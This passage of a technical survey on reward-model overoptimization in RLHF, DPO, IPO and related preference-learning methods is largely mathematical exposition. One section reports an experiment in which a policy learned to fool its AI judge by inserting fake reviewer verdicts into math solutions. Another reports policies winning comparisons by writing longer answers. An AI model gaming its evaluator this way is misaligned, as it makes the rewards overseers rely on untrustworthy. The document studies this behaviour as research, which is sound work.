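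*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) criticizes most theoretical work in the field for assuming that such cycles don't occur. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites earlier reports of cycles in human feedback and in labels from language models.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) therefore replaces the reward model with a preference model. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) defines this as a model that takes a prompt and two answers and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers the first. If preferences form a cycle, there may be no best answer, because each one loses to another. Training instead looks for a Nash equilibrium, which is a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time.

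Suppose people prefer answer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks A first, because A wins most often overall. A policy that maximizes this model's reward always gives A, although people prefer C to A. The equilibrium policy gives C two-thirds of the time and A and B one-sixth of the time each. It wins half its comparisons against each answer.

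*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* adds a KL penalty, which guarantees that there is only one equilibrium. Its Nash-MD algorithm trains the policy to give answers that are preferred to those from a mixture of the current policy and the initial one. The paper proves that the algorithm reaches the equilibrium when the policy is a simple table of probabilities, and tests related algorithms for neural networks on text summarization.

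These methods avoid the error of fitting a Bradley–Terry model to preferences that don't follow it. But they don't make overfitting less likely, and they could make it worse. If each pair among three answers were labeled by a coin flip, the labels would form a cycle a quarter of the time. A model that scores each answer separately can't fit all three labels in a cycle, but a model that takes both answers as input can memorize them.

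### Does a richer preference model resist exploitation?

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) compared a Bradley–Terry reward model with a preference model that allows cycles, both trained on the same dataset of comparisons. The preference model represents each answer separately, as an arrow in each of several planes, and compares two answers by the angles between their arrows. In a single plane, three arrows 120 degrees apart form a cycle in which each answer beats the next about 70% of the time, on the model's simplest scale.

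The researchers used each model to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model from Meta. They tested the trained policies with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a policy's answers to 805 prompts with reference answers. GPT-4 Turbo tends to favor long answers, so the main figure is a length-adjusted win rate. Ordinary GRPO with the Bradley–Terry reward reached 41.9%. The researchers' method, GPRL, used the preference model with three planes and reached 56.5%, and its answers were shorter.

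GPRL differs from ordinary GRPO in more than its preference model. It normalizes the advantages separately in each plane so that no single aspect of quality can dominate. It also monitors whether one plane is taking over and, if so, reduces its weight and strengthens the KL penalty. Normalizing all the planes together lowered the result to 52.3%, and turning off the monitor lowered the result by 3.7 points. With a single plane, the method reached only 44.2%. That version can already represent a cycle, although Umer and colleagues treat it as a form of scalar reward. The gain therefore seems to come mostly from having several separate measures of quality rather than from allowing cycles.

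The paper's baselines support the same conclusion. The researchers ran two earlier training methods, SPPO and GPO, with both kinds of model at two sizes. In all four comparisons, switching from Bradley–Terry to the preference model lowered the length-adjusted win rate by 1.4 to 4.5 points. Answers became 17% to 65% longer, and the unadjusted win rate rose. The policies had apparently learned to win by writing more. The preference model represents preferences more fully, but it didn't prevent this and may have made it worse.

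### A pairwise reward that failed faster

The clearest evidence against rewarding wins comes from a Google DeepMind experiment on mathematics problems. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) trained a policy based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its judge. In the baseline, the judge read one solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. It did this eight times, and the reward was the share of favorable verdicts. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure progress.

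The policy soon learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments written as if by the judge or another reviewer. The paper's main finding is that adding a second player to criticize each solution slows this exploitation.

The researchers also tried pairwise rewards. They showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and gave a reward of 1 to the one it picked as better and 0 to the other. The policy exploited this reward faster than the baseline, although the researchers had hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge less likely to accept an incorrect one. Kenton and colleagues found that pairwise training was more efficient at producing solutions the judge preferred, but the judge's choices depended on more than correctness.

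This experiment was preliminary. It used the whole dataset for training, with no validation set, and the researchers didn't study the pairwise policy's solutions in detail. They did give the baseline seven verdicts per solution instead of eight, so that both methods used the same number of judgments. A difference in the amount of feedback therefore can't explain the result.

The exploitation also carried over to new problems, so it wasn't just memorization of the training problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained the policies on only a fifth of the problems, a policy rewarded by an automatic answer checker earned much less on new problems than on old ones. With the AI judge, the difference was small. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one problem to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. Testing a policy on held-out problems won't reveal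 such exploitation if the same judge grades them.

### Why a judge of pairs may be easier to distract

A judge that must choose a winner has to find some difference between two answers, even if they are equally good. If each solution has a two-thirds chance of being correct, both are correct or both are wrong in five out of nine pairs. The actual share would be higher, because some problems are easier than others. The judge has to decide these pairs by something other than the final answer, such as style or confidence, and the policy learns from each decision. A judge that reads one solution at a time can give two correct solutions the same reward.

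*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) measured how AI judges handle such pairs. The researchers generated answers that all followed a prompt's formatting instructions, then rewrote some to be more assertive, long-winded or flattering without changing the formatting. Four open language models judged only how well the answers followed the instructions. When the models scored answers separately, they gave the two versions the same score 85% to 93% of the time. When they compared the versions directly, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, even though the prompt allowed ties.

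In another test, the judges first evaluated ordinary pairs of answers. The researchers then rewrote the losing answer in one of the three styles and had the judges evaluate the pair again. On average, the rewriting reversed about 35% of preferences when judges compared the answers directly, but only 9% when they scored each answer separately. The larger models were about as easy to distract as the smaller ones.

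The 9% figure may be low partly because separate scores barely change between answers. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would never change its scores, but the policy would learn nothing from it. Some of the rewritten answers may also have been better than the originals, since these prompts had no objective standard of quality. The first test is more convincing on this point because a program could check the formatting. Both tests used AI judges, so they don't show that people are equally easy to distract when they compare answers.

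### Why the image and mathematics results differ

Image quality is a matter of degree, so the second-best image in a group is usually a good one, but a mathematical answer is either right or wrong. Suppose only one solution in a group of 16 is correct. If a perfect judge scores each solution separately, the correct one gets an advantage of 3.87 and each wrong one gets −0.26. If a perfect pairwise judge ranks the correct solution first but has to rank the wrong ones by how convincing they look, the correct solution's advantage falls to 1.63 and the most convincing wrong solution gets 1.41. Training then reinforces that wrong solution almost as strongly as the correct one. Capping outliers helps when an extreme score is an error, but it does harm here because the outlier is the only correct answer.

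The judges also differed. Pref-GRPO used a model trained to compare images, while Kenton and colleagues deliberately chose a general language model that was weaker than the policy it judged. A written solution can also include claims aimed at the judge, such as a fake verdict, which is harder to do in an image.

The mathematics experiment also had a stricter test of success, because Kenton and colleagues could compare the policy's answers with the correct ones. Wang and colleagues relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro to check the images for UniGenBench, and it agreed with the majority of five human annotators on 83% of 400 sampled checks. If UnifiedReward-Think and Gemini share a weakness, a policy that exploits it will raise both its reward and its benchmark score.

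## Training without a separate reward model

In the mathematics experiment, a policy rewarded by an AI judge learned to exploit that judge, whether the judge scored solutions or picked winners. DPO uses no judge or reward model during policy training, so the policy seems to have nothing to exploit. This is the most direct argument that learning from preferences overfits less than learning an explicit reward model, but its validity depends on what replaces the reward model.

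### From the penalized objective to DPO

The derivation starts from the objective of the standard pipeline. For a single prompt $x$, the policy should maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, works through the algebra in small steps. First, multiply the reference policy's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, which is larger for answers with higher rewards. The results don't add up to 1, so divide them by their sum, $Z(x)$. This gives a new distribution:

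$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of this distribution:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

If we substitute this for $r$ in the objective, the reference policy drops out and what remains is

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself.

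Suppose the reference policy gives answer A a probability of 20% and answer B 80%, their rewards are 2 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1. Multiplying the probabilities by $e^2$ and $e^0$ gives 1.48 and 0.80, which add up to 2.28. Dividing each by this sum gives the best policy's probabilities, 65% for A and 35% for B.

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. It is easy to calculate when there are only two answers, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces has about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 pieces each. DPO avoids calculating the sum because the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

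In the example, A's log-probability relative to the reference policy is $\log(0.65/0.20)=1.18$ and B's is $\log(0.35/0.80)=-0.82$. Both are lower than the true rewards by $\log Z=0.82$, so the difference between them is still exactly 2.

DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$. The *implicit reward* of an answer is

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)},$$

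and the loss on a comparison in which the judge preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$ is

$$\log\left(1+e^{-u}\right),\qquad u=\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss from the standard pipeline, with implicit rewards in place of a reward model's scores. The policy starts out equal to the reference policy, so every implicit reward is initially 0. Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, although both may fall. The update's weight is $1/(1+e^{u})$, which is 0.5 when the implicit reward gap $u$ is 0 and 0.12 when it is 2, so DPO learns most from the pairs it ranks wrongly or barely separates.

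Dropping the reward model therefore depends partly on the choice of label. With a single rating, $Z(x)$ would remain in the formula and would have to be estimated during training.

### The case for DPO

The usual explanation for overoptimization in the standard pipeline is that the reward model learns from limited data and PPO then uses it to score new answers, some of them unlike anything in those data. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that neither condition seems to hold for DPO, which trains no separate reward model and generates no new answers.

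*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, argued for it on different grounds, describing RLHF as complex and often unstable and offering a single loss that needs no reinforcement learning. When the researchers tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, though they had hardly tuned $\beta$. PPO reached 57% at its best sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. In another test, where the policy had to write text with positive sentiment, DPO earned the highest reward at every KL divergence.

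These results suggest that DPO optimizes its objective well, but they don't test whether it overfits less. The paper raises the question of how overoptimization would appear in a method like DPO but doesn't answer it.

Some early readers also credited DPO with avoiding the limits of a separate reward model, which may be too small to capture everything that people prefer. Avoiding those limits reduces underfitting, but it can leave the model more able to overfit, because a model flexible enough to capture every pattern in people's preferences can also learn the errors in their labels.

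### The policy is now the reward model

DPO's derivation rewrites the reward as $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy, so the policy also serves as the reward model. In the standard pipeline, a reward model can give a bad answer too high a reward without affecting the policy, if the policy never produces that answer during training. In DPO, the same error makes the policy more likely to produce the answer. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an implicit reward of 1 means the answer is about 22,000 times as probable as it was under the reference policy.

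The loss does not depend on most of these probabilities, because it is calculated only from the answers in the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with three possible answers to one prompt. One judge prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. A policy that gives A and B 50% each therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 1% each and C 98%.

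An explicit reward model trained on these two labels would also have no information about C. But PPO samples answers from the policy and applies the KL penalty to them. If the reward model scored C no higher than A and B, the penalty would keep C near its original probability. DPO doesn't sample answers, so C can become more probable without affecting the loss.

In this example, a policy that starts as the reference policy already has the lowest possible loss, so changing it cannot lower the loss. The example shows what the loss permits, which may differ from what training does. In practice, training often does move probability to answers outside the data, because the loss depends only on the gap between two implicit rewards. Suppose the preferred and the rejected answer both start at 10%, and training lowers the first to 5% and the second to 0.5%. With $\beta$ at 1, the loss falls from 0.69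 to 0.10. The 14.5 percentage points that the two answers lost have gone to answers that no judge compared.

Rafailov and colleagues tested this on a task small enough to list every possible answer. Each answer was a path through a tree with three branches at each step. They first trained a small neural network to imitate three paths, then trained it on a single comparison between two of them. With DPO and two related losses, a substantial share of the probability moved to paths that were not in the training data. Repeated DPO runs also gave different results, as expected if many policies minimize the loss equally well. A single comparison is an extreme case, chosen to exaggerate the shortage of data.

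A lower probability for the preferred answer isn't always a bad sign. Developers usually train the reference policy to imitate the preferred answers, so almost any change from that policy makes those answers less likely on average. In language-model experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found that quality at first improved as these probabilities fell, then worsened as they fell further.

### Overoptimization doesn't require reinforcement learning

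Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2022 experiment, in which a large gold model stood in for human judges, is best known for its results with PPO. However, Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. This method doesn't train the policy at all. The gold score still rose and then fell, following

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),$$

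where $d$ is again the square root of the KL divergence and the curve peaks at $d=a/(2b)$. The researchers chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. Dropping reinforcement learning is therefore not enough to prevent overoptimization, as long as something still selects answers by a flawed reward.

They also varied the size of the learned reward model, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the amount of training data. The decline was smaller with larger reward models. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that point, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization.

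Gao and colleagues discuss four ways in which optimizing a learned reward can go wrong and use two of them to explain the shape of their curves. If the learned reward equals the true reward plus random noise, choosing answers with high scores partly selects for noise. Under their assumptions, this makes the true reward rise more slowly than the learned one but never makes it fall. They attribute the fall they observed mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores, even past the point where length stops helping.

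This explanation also applies when there is no separate reward model. A policy trained with DPO also learns from a limited set of answers, and its implicit reward extends whatever pattern the policy learned from them to all other answers.

### Quality also rises and falls with DPO

In 2024, a group including Rafailov and Finn, who had both worked on the original DPO paper, tested this by training Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Besides DPO, they tried IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two implicit rewards, and SLiC, which stops widening the gap once it is large enough. They ran each method with seven values of $\beta$, where a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference policy. GPT-4 then compared the policies' summaries of 256 new posts with those in the dataset.

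With all three losses, the win rate first rose with the KL divergence and then fell. When $\beta$ was small, most policies performed best after about 180 updates, a quarter of one pass over the data. After that, the KL divergence kept growing while the win rate dropped. The researchers tested only a few points in each run, so the real peaks may be somewhat earlier or later.

Memorizing labels probably doesn't cause such an early decline. During the first pass every comparison is new, so the updates should, on average, also lower the loss on comparisons not yet used in training. The decline seems to happen because a low loss on pairs of existing summaries doesn't guarantee that the policy will produce good new ones. Consistent with this, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward had much relation to the win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because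 larger models did better on both these measures and the win rate. A developer who relies on the loss and accuracy during training could therefore miss the peak.

The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest model was less prone to it. With IPO, the largest model showed little or no decline. Smaller models also relied more on length. Length alone explained more of the variation in implicit reward among their summaries, much as in the example from Gao and colleagues. But length didn't account for all of the overoptimization, because a version of DPO that corrects for length overoptimized too.

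The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to PPO also fits these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$, the form they used for best-of-$n$, fits about equally well, so the data don't favor the PPO formula in particular and are only weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

The researchers trained each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance. They found the same rise and fall when they trained another model, Gemma 2 2B, on comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They ran no PPO policies, so the study shows that DPO overoptimizes but not whether it does so more or less than the standard pipeline. Comparing its curves with those Gao and colleagues published in 2022 wouldn't settle this, because Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$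 for the same improvement, and they warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods.

### Later experiments

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) repeated the test on Reddit summaries with two passes over the data. With $\beta$ at 0.01, every existing direct method except χPO overoptimized, including methods with extra terms meant to prevent it. Policies typically peaked after 30% to 40% of the data. The paper's remedy uses importance sampling, which reweights old data to resemble what the current policy would produce. At this setting, it avoided the decline by keeping the policy much closer to the reference policy. With $\beta$ at 0.1, its policy moved further from the reference policy than those of the other methods and still gave better results, which suggests that the remedy does more than stop training early.

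The pattern also appears outside language. *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models* (2025) trained models that generate the movements of several agents at once and varied the amount of preference data. With only one ranking for every two training examples, the policy got worse as it moved away from the reference policy. With more rankings, the policy performed better at the same KL divergence, though its quality eventually fell as it moved further away. Gao and colleagues had found the same benefit from more data with explicit reward models.

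By 2025 researchers treated the rise and fall as an established property of direct methods. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as common to all the variants and proposes controlling the KL penalty during training. The method's best result across four values of $\beta$ was better than DPO's. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) continued the search for a guarantee.

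Developers can limit the damage by choosing a larger $\beta$, but they have to set it before training. Lambert notes that DPO optimizes directly toward the solution implied by the dataset and $\beta$. Reinforcement learning applies the penalty to each newly sampled answer, and some developers adjust the penalty's strength during training.

### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an upper limit on how much improvement a set of comparisons can support. The limit holds with or without a reward model.

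In their theoretical model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer is suitable for a given prompt with probability $p$, which loosely represents how much the answers to different prompts overlap. A judge makes $M$ comparisons, and the policy may move at most a KL divergence of $K$ from the reference policy. Its average reward can then exceed the reference policy's by at most

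$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\big(K,\;\log(1+2pM)\big)}.$$

One quantity in the minimum comes from the limit on how far the policy can move, and the other comes from the data. Picking the best of $n$ answers moves the policy by a KL divergence of a little under $\log n$, and the best of $n$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean. A tight limit on KL divergence therefore restricts how selective the policy can be. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about other answers, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$.

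With $p=0.01$ and a policy free to move as far as it needs, the ceiling rises slowly:

| Comparisons | Suitable answers judged | Ceiling on the gain | KL divergence beyond which only data matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 2.5σ | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 3.3σ | 5.3 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 3.9σ | 7.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 4.5σ | 9.9 |

The first tenfold increase in comparisons adds about 0.8σ, and the next two add only about 0.6σ each. The last column gives a rule for how far the policy should move, a distance that grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. Moving less misses some of the possible gain, while moving further can't raise the maximum gain and risks overoptimization.

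The proof holds however the policy uses the comparisons, so the limit applies to DPO as much as to a policy trained against a reward model. Changing the type of label wouldn't raise the limit either, because the proof uses only the number of answers the judges have seen. If they had rated the same $2M$ answers instead of comparing them, the limit would be the same.

Although the two methods share a limit, one may get closer to it than the other. The limit also doesn't explain why quality falls. The paper's proof includes an ideal reward model, which assigns each answer its expected true reward given all the comparisons. A policy that optimizes this model never gets worse as $K$ increases, because answers nobody has judged receive the average score. Quality falls because learned rewards are wrong about unfamiliar answers, and a method that made fewer such errors could avoid the decline without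 exceeding the limit.

The assumption of independent rewards is also strong. Under it, a comparison gives no information about answers outside the pair, except what the ranking of judged answers implies. Real models do generalize from one answer to others, since both explicit and implicit rewards can pick up features such as clarity or correctness. The theory represents this only through $p$. It also assumes that developers choose all the pairs before seeing any results, so it doesn't cover training that collects new comparisons as the policy improves.

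### Testing the slow growth

Aouad and colleagues tested whether real reward models follow the predicted curve. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a gold model in place of human judges. Theirs had 70 billion parameters and labeled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these labeled pairs, then used each reward model to select among 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

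They selected answers using best-of-$n$ and tilting, which reweights the sampled answers by $e^{r/\beta}$, the same formula that gives the best policy in the derivation of DPO. For each reward model, they recorded the highest gold score at any strength of selection and checked which curve best described how this peak grew with $M$. The table shows the share of the variation that each curve explains under tilting, for the four settings where the paper reports all the figures.

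| Reward model | Labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | No noise | 99.1% | 98.8% | 79.5% | 56.4% |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 94.7% | 94.9% | 76.7% | 52.7% |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 95.3% | 94.8% | 73.4% | 50.2% |
| 4 billion | No noise | 97.0% | 96.3% | 72.1% | 47.6% |

The peak clearly grows much more slowly than $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. The evidence that it grows as $\sqrt{\log M}$ rather than $\log M$ is weaker, because the two curves are almost indistinguishable for the smallest reward model and differ significantly only for the larger models trained on noise-free labels. Each fit also has two free constants, so the experiment tests the shape of the curve but not the height of the ceiling.

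In the noisy setting, 33.6% of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking, yet the peak still grew in roughly the same way. This agrees with the theory, in which random label errors do not change the ceiling, although a policy may need more comparisons to approach it.

The researchers increased $M$ by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons per prompt, whereas most preference datasets have one or a few. They also used the gold model to find each peak, which a developer with only human labels can't do. They learned only explicit rewards and trained no policy, so for DPO the slow growth is still a prediction of the theory.

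## Comparison labels can be overfitted too

The ceiling that Aouad and colleagues derived is the best anyone could do with a given set of comparisons. Developers may fall well short of it, partly because the Bradley–Terry loss allows a single judgment to widen the gap between two scores without limit, while squared error on ratings limits the gap. On this view, overfitting is more likely with comparisons than with ratings, whether or not developers train a separate reward model.

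### One label, no finite gap

Suppose ten judges compare answers A and B, and seven prefer A. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the model predicts a 70% chance of preferring A, which requires a reward gap of $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. If only one judge compares the answers and prefers A, the loss keeps falling as the predicted chance approaches 100%, which no finite gap can reach. If that judge instead rates A 7 and B 6, squared error is lowest at a gap of exactly 1.

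The problem comes from fitting a two-valued label with a logistic loss, so it isn't limited to comparisons. Fitting a single thumbs up this way also pushes the answer's score toward infinity.

*Label smoothing* is a simple remedy. The developer trains the model as if A had won 90% of the time instead of always, so the best reward gap becomes $\log(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$. In DPO, reaching that gap can still move the policy very far from the reference policy. The implicit reward is $\beta$ times a log-probability ratio, so when $\beta$ is 0.1, a reward gap of 2.2 requires a gap of 22 between the two responses' log-probability ratios. The probability of A relative to B must then be about 3.5 billion times what it was under the reference policy.

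The gap grows toward infinity slowly during training. If gradient descent adjusts one pair's gap directly, training for ten times as many steps adds only about 2.3 to it, so stopping early helps.

Whether the gaps grow without limit also depends on how much the model can memorize. Suppose ten different pairs are each judged once, and the longer answer wins in seven. A model whose only input is which answer is longer will learn a gap of 0.85, the same as from ten votes on one pair that split seven to three. A model that can distinguish every pair can fit all ten labels, so all ten gaps keep growing. Large language models are closer to the second case.

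Developers could also ask more judges to compare each pair. If 73% of people prefer A, three judges are unanimous 41% of the time and ten judges only 4%. But ten votes on one pair take as much labeling work as one vote on each of ten pairs.

### Why the KL penalty may not help

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show how one-sided labels can defeat the KL penalty. They start from a general objective:

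$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $p(y\succ y')$ is the probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$, $\mu$ is the distribution the compared answers came from, and $\tau$ corresponds to $\beta$. $\Psi$ can be any non-decreasing function. If the Bradley–Terry model is true and $\Psi(p)=\log(p/(1-p))$, this objective has the same best policy as RLHF and DPO.

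That choice of $\Psi$ heavily rewards near-certain wins. Raising an answer's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% adds as much reward as raising it from 50% to 91%, and a 100% chance gives infinite reward. But the penalty stays finite. If the reference policy gives A and B 50% each, a policy that always gives A has a KL divergence of 0.69 and a penalty of $0.69\,\tau$. No value of $\tau$ can outweigh an infinite reward gap, so the best policy never gives B.

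People rarely agree completely, but small samples of their judgments often do. Azar and colleagues use the example of a true preference rate of 80% for A. With three labels, there is a 51% chance that all three favor A, and the data then look the same as if everyone preferred A.

The researchers acknowledge that this problem applies to both pipelines in principle, but argue that the standard pipeline is safer in practice because its reward model underfits. Developers regularize the reward model, so it never reaches the infinite rewards that would minimize its loss. Suppose A's reward exceeds B's by only 3, and the reference policy is equally likely to give either. The best policy then gives A 95% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and 57% when $\beta$ is 10, so the penalty has an effect again. DPO loses this accidental protection by dropping the reward model, and a policy that fully minimized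 the DPO loss would give A every time at either setting.

I find this argument incomplete, because DPO training stops early too. If it stops when the implicit reward gap is 3, the policy gives A exactly as often as in the standard pipeline. The protection exists only if DPO fits one-sided labels more closely than a reward model does before training ends, and the paper doesn't measure this.

### A comparison loss with a finite target

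The paper's own remedy, IPO, sets $\Psi(p)=p$, which can't exceed 1. The resulting loss works on the log-probability gap

$$h=\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)},$$

where the judge preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$. Each comparison enters the loss in both orders. In the preferred order the target for the gap is $1/\tau$, and in the reversed order it is 0. Reversing the order only changes the sign of $h$, so the best compromise lies halfway between the two targets, and the loss reduces to

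$$\left(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

up to constants. This is a squared error with a finite target, like the loss on a rating. With $\tau$ at 0.1 the target is 5, which makes A about 148 times more probable relative to B than before. If the reference policy gives each answer 50%, the IPO policy gives A 99.3% of the time when $\tau$ is 0.1, 62% when it is 1, and 51% when it is 10.

Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on problems with three possible actions and no language model. In one test, each pair of actions was compared once, and the results formed a consistent ranking. After 18,000 steps, DPO always chose the top action, whatever the value of $\tau$, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when $\tau$ was large. In another test, they report that DPO drove the probability of an action that never won to zero. But the comparisons they list for that test never include that action,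 so neither loss could have changed its probability. The list probably contains a mistake.

A finite target limits the damage from a wrong label but doesn't correct the label. If the judge picked the worse answer, IPO trains toward the same gap of 5 in the wrong direction. It also treats one vote as stronger evidence than ten mixed ones, since seven wins in ten give a target gap of only 2. In the experiments on Reddit summaries, most policies trained with IPO still got better and then worse, so a finite target on the training pairs evidently doesn't prevent that decline.

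### Pairs that judges rarely compare

Reward models can get worse after one pass through the training data, and Zhu, Jordan and Jiao attribute this to the uneven coverage of preference data. In their example, one pair of options is compared a thousand times and another pair only once, and that single comparison decides which option the policy picks.

A larger dataset does not necessarily solve this. Zhu and colleagues prove it with a case in which each of $n$ comparisons has a $1/n$ chance of involving the rare pair. However large $n$ is, the rare pair appears exactly once about 37% of the time, and the worse option wins that comparison 27% of the time. In about one dataset in ten, the learned rewards therefore favor the worse option by an infinite gap. If the rare pair made up a fixed share of the data, the learned rewards would approach the true ones as the dataset grew. But preference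 datasets often grow by adding new prompts with new answers, so most pairs remain rare.

The same paper explains why a short training run avoids the failure. If all rewards start equal, one gradient step on the whole dataset changes each option's reward in proportion to its wins minus its losses. In the example, the best option has about 460 more wins than losses, while the option compared only once has at most one more. The best option therefore gets the highest reward even if it lost that one comparison. A full pass over a real dataset consists of many updates, so this only roughly explains why one pass is safe.

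The paper's method, *iterative data smoothing*, lets training continue by changing the labels along with the model:

1. Start with the judges' labels, 1 if the first answer won and 0 if it lost.
2. Update the reward model on the current labels.
3. Use the updated model to predict the probability that the first answer wins each comparison.
4. Replace each label with a weighted average of its old value and this prediction, then return to step 2.

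Suppose a label is 1, the model predicts 0.6, and the prediction gets a weight of 0.7. The new label is $0.3\times1+0.7\times0.6=0.72$, and the reward gap that best fits it falls from infinity to 0.94. If judges have compared a pair many times, the reward model learns the right gap before the labels have moved much. But the label of a rarely compared pair moves toward one half before the model has learned a large gap, so the model scores the two answers about equally.

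The method still needs a stopping point. Zhu and colleagues prove that the process stops changing only when every label is one half and every gap is zero. Their guarantee of accurate rewards requires the weight on the predictions times the number of rounds to stay small. Their language-model experiments used a weight of 0.7, which is too large for that guarantee.

In those experiments, a 6-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true rewards and labeled pairs of dialogue answers by sampling from the Bradley–Terry probabilities. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 125 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. With ordinary training, the test loss began to rise after one or two passes. With iterative smoothing, it kept falling until training converged, although the researchers also went back to the best checkpoint after each pass, which makes a rise less likely.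 They then used PPO to train a small policy against the version of each reward model with the lowest validation loss. The true reward declined after a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward model but kept growing with the smoothed one. Early stopping alone can't explain the difference, because both reward models were selected by validation loss.

### Training on the same answers many times

In 2022, the InstructGPT team's reward model overfitted in a single pass over its training data. It had trained on each answer several times during that pass, because rankings yield overlapping pairs. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, with each answer in eight of them, while rating the nine answers individually would use each one once.

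The team then processed each whole ranking at once, which removed the repeated updates but still left the gap between scores unbounded. The top answer in a ranking beats all the others, so raising its score always lowers the Bradley–Terry loss, however high the score already is.

The contrast with Gao, Schulman and Hilton's noise-free experiment suggests that label noise may make such repetition more harmful. Zhu and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their labels contained random errors and their reward models overfitted after one or two passes.

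### Correcting for a known share of wrong labels

If a developer knows that a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is flipped, the loss can allow for it. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare two ways of doing so. Write $L$ for the DPO loss on the label as recorded and $L'$ for the loss on the opposite label. Conservative DPO (cDPO) is label smoothing and uses

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L+\varepsilon\,L'.$$

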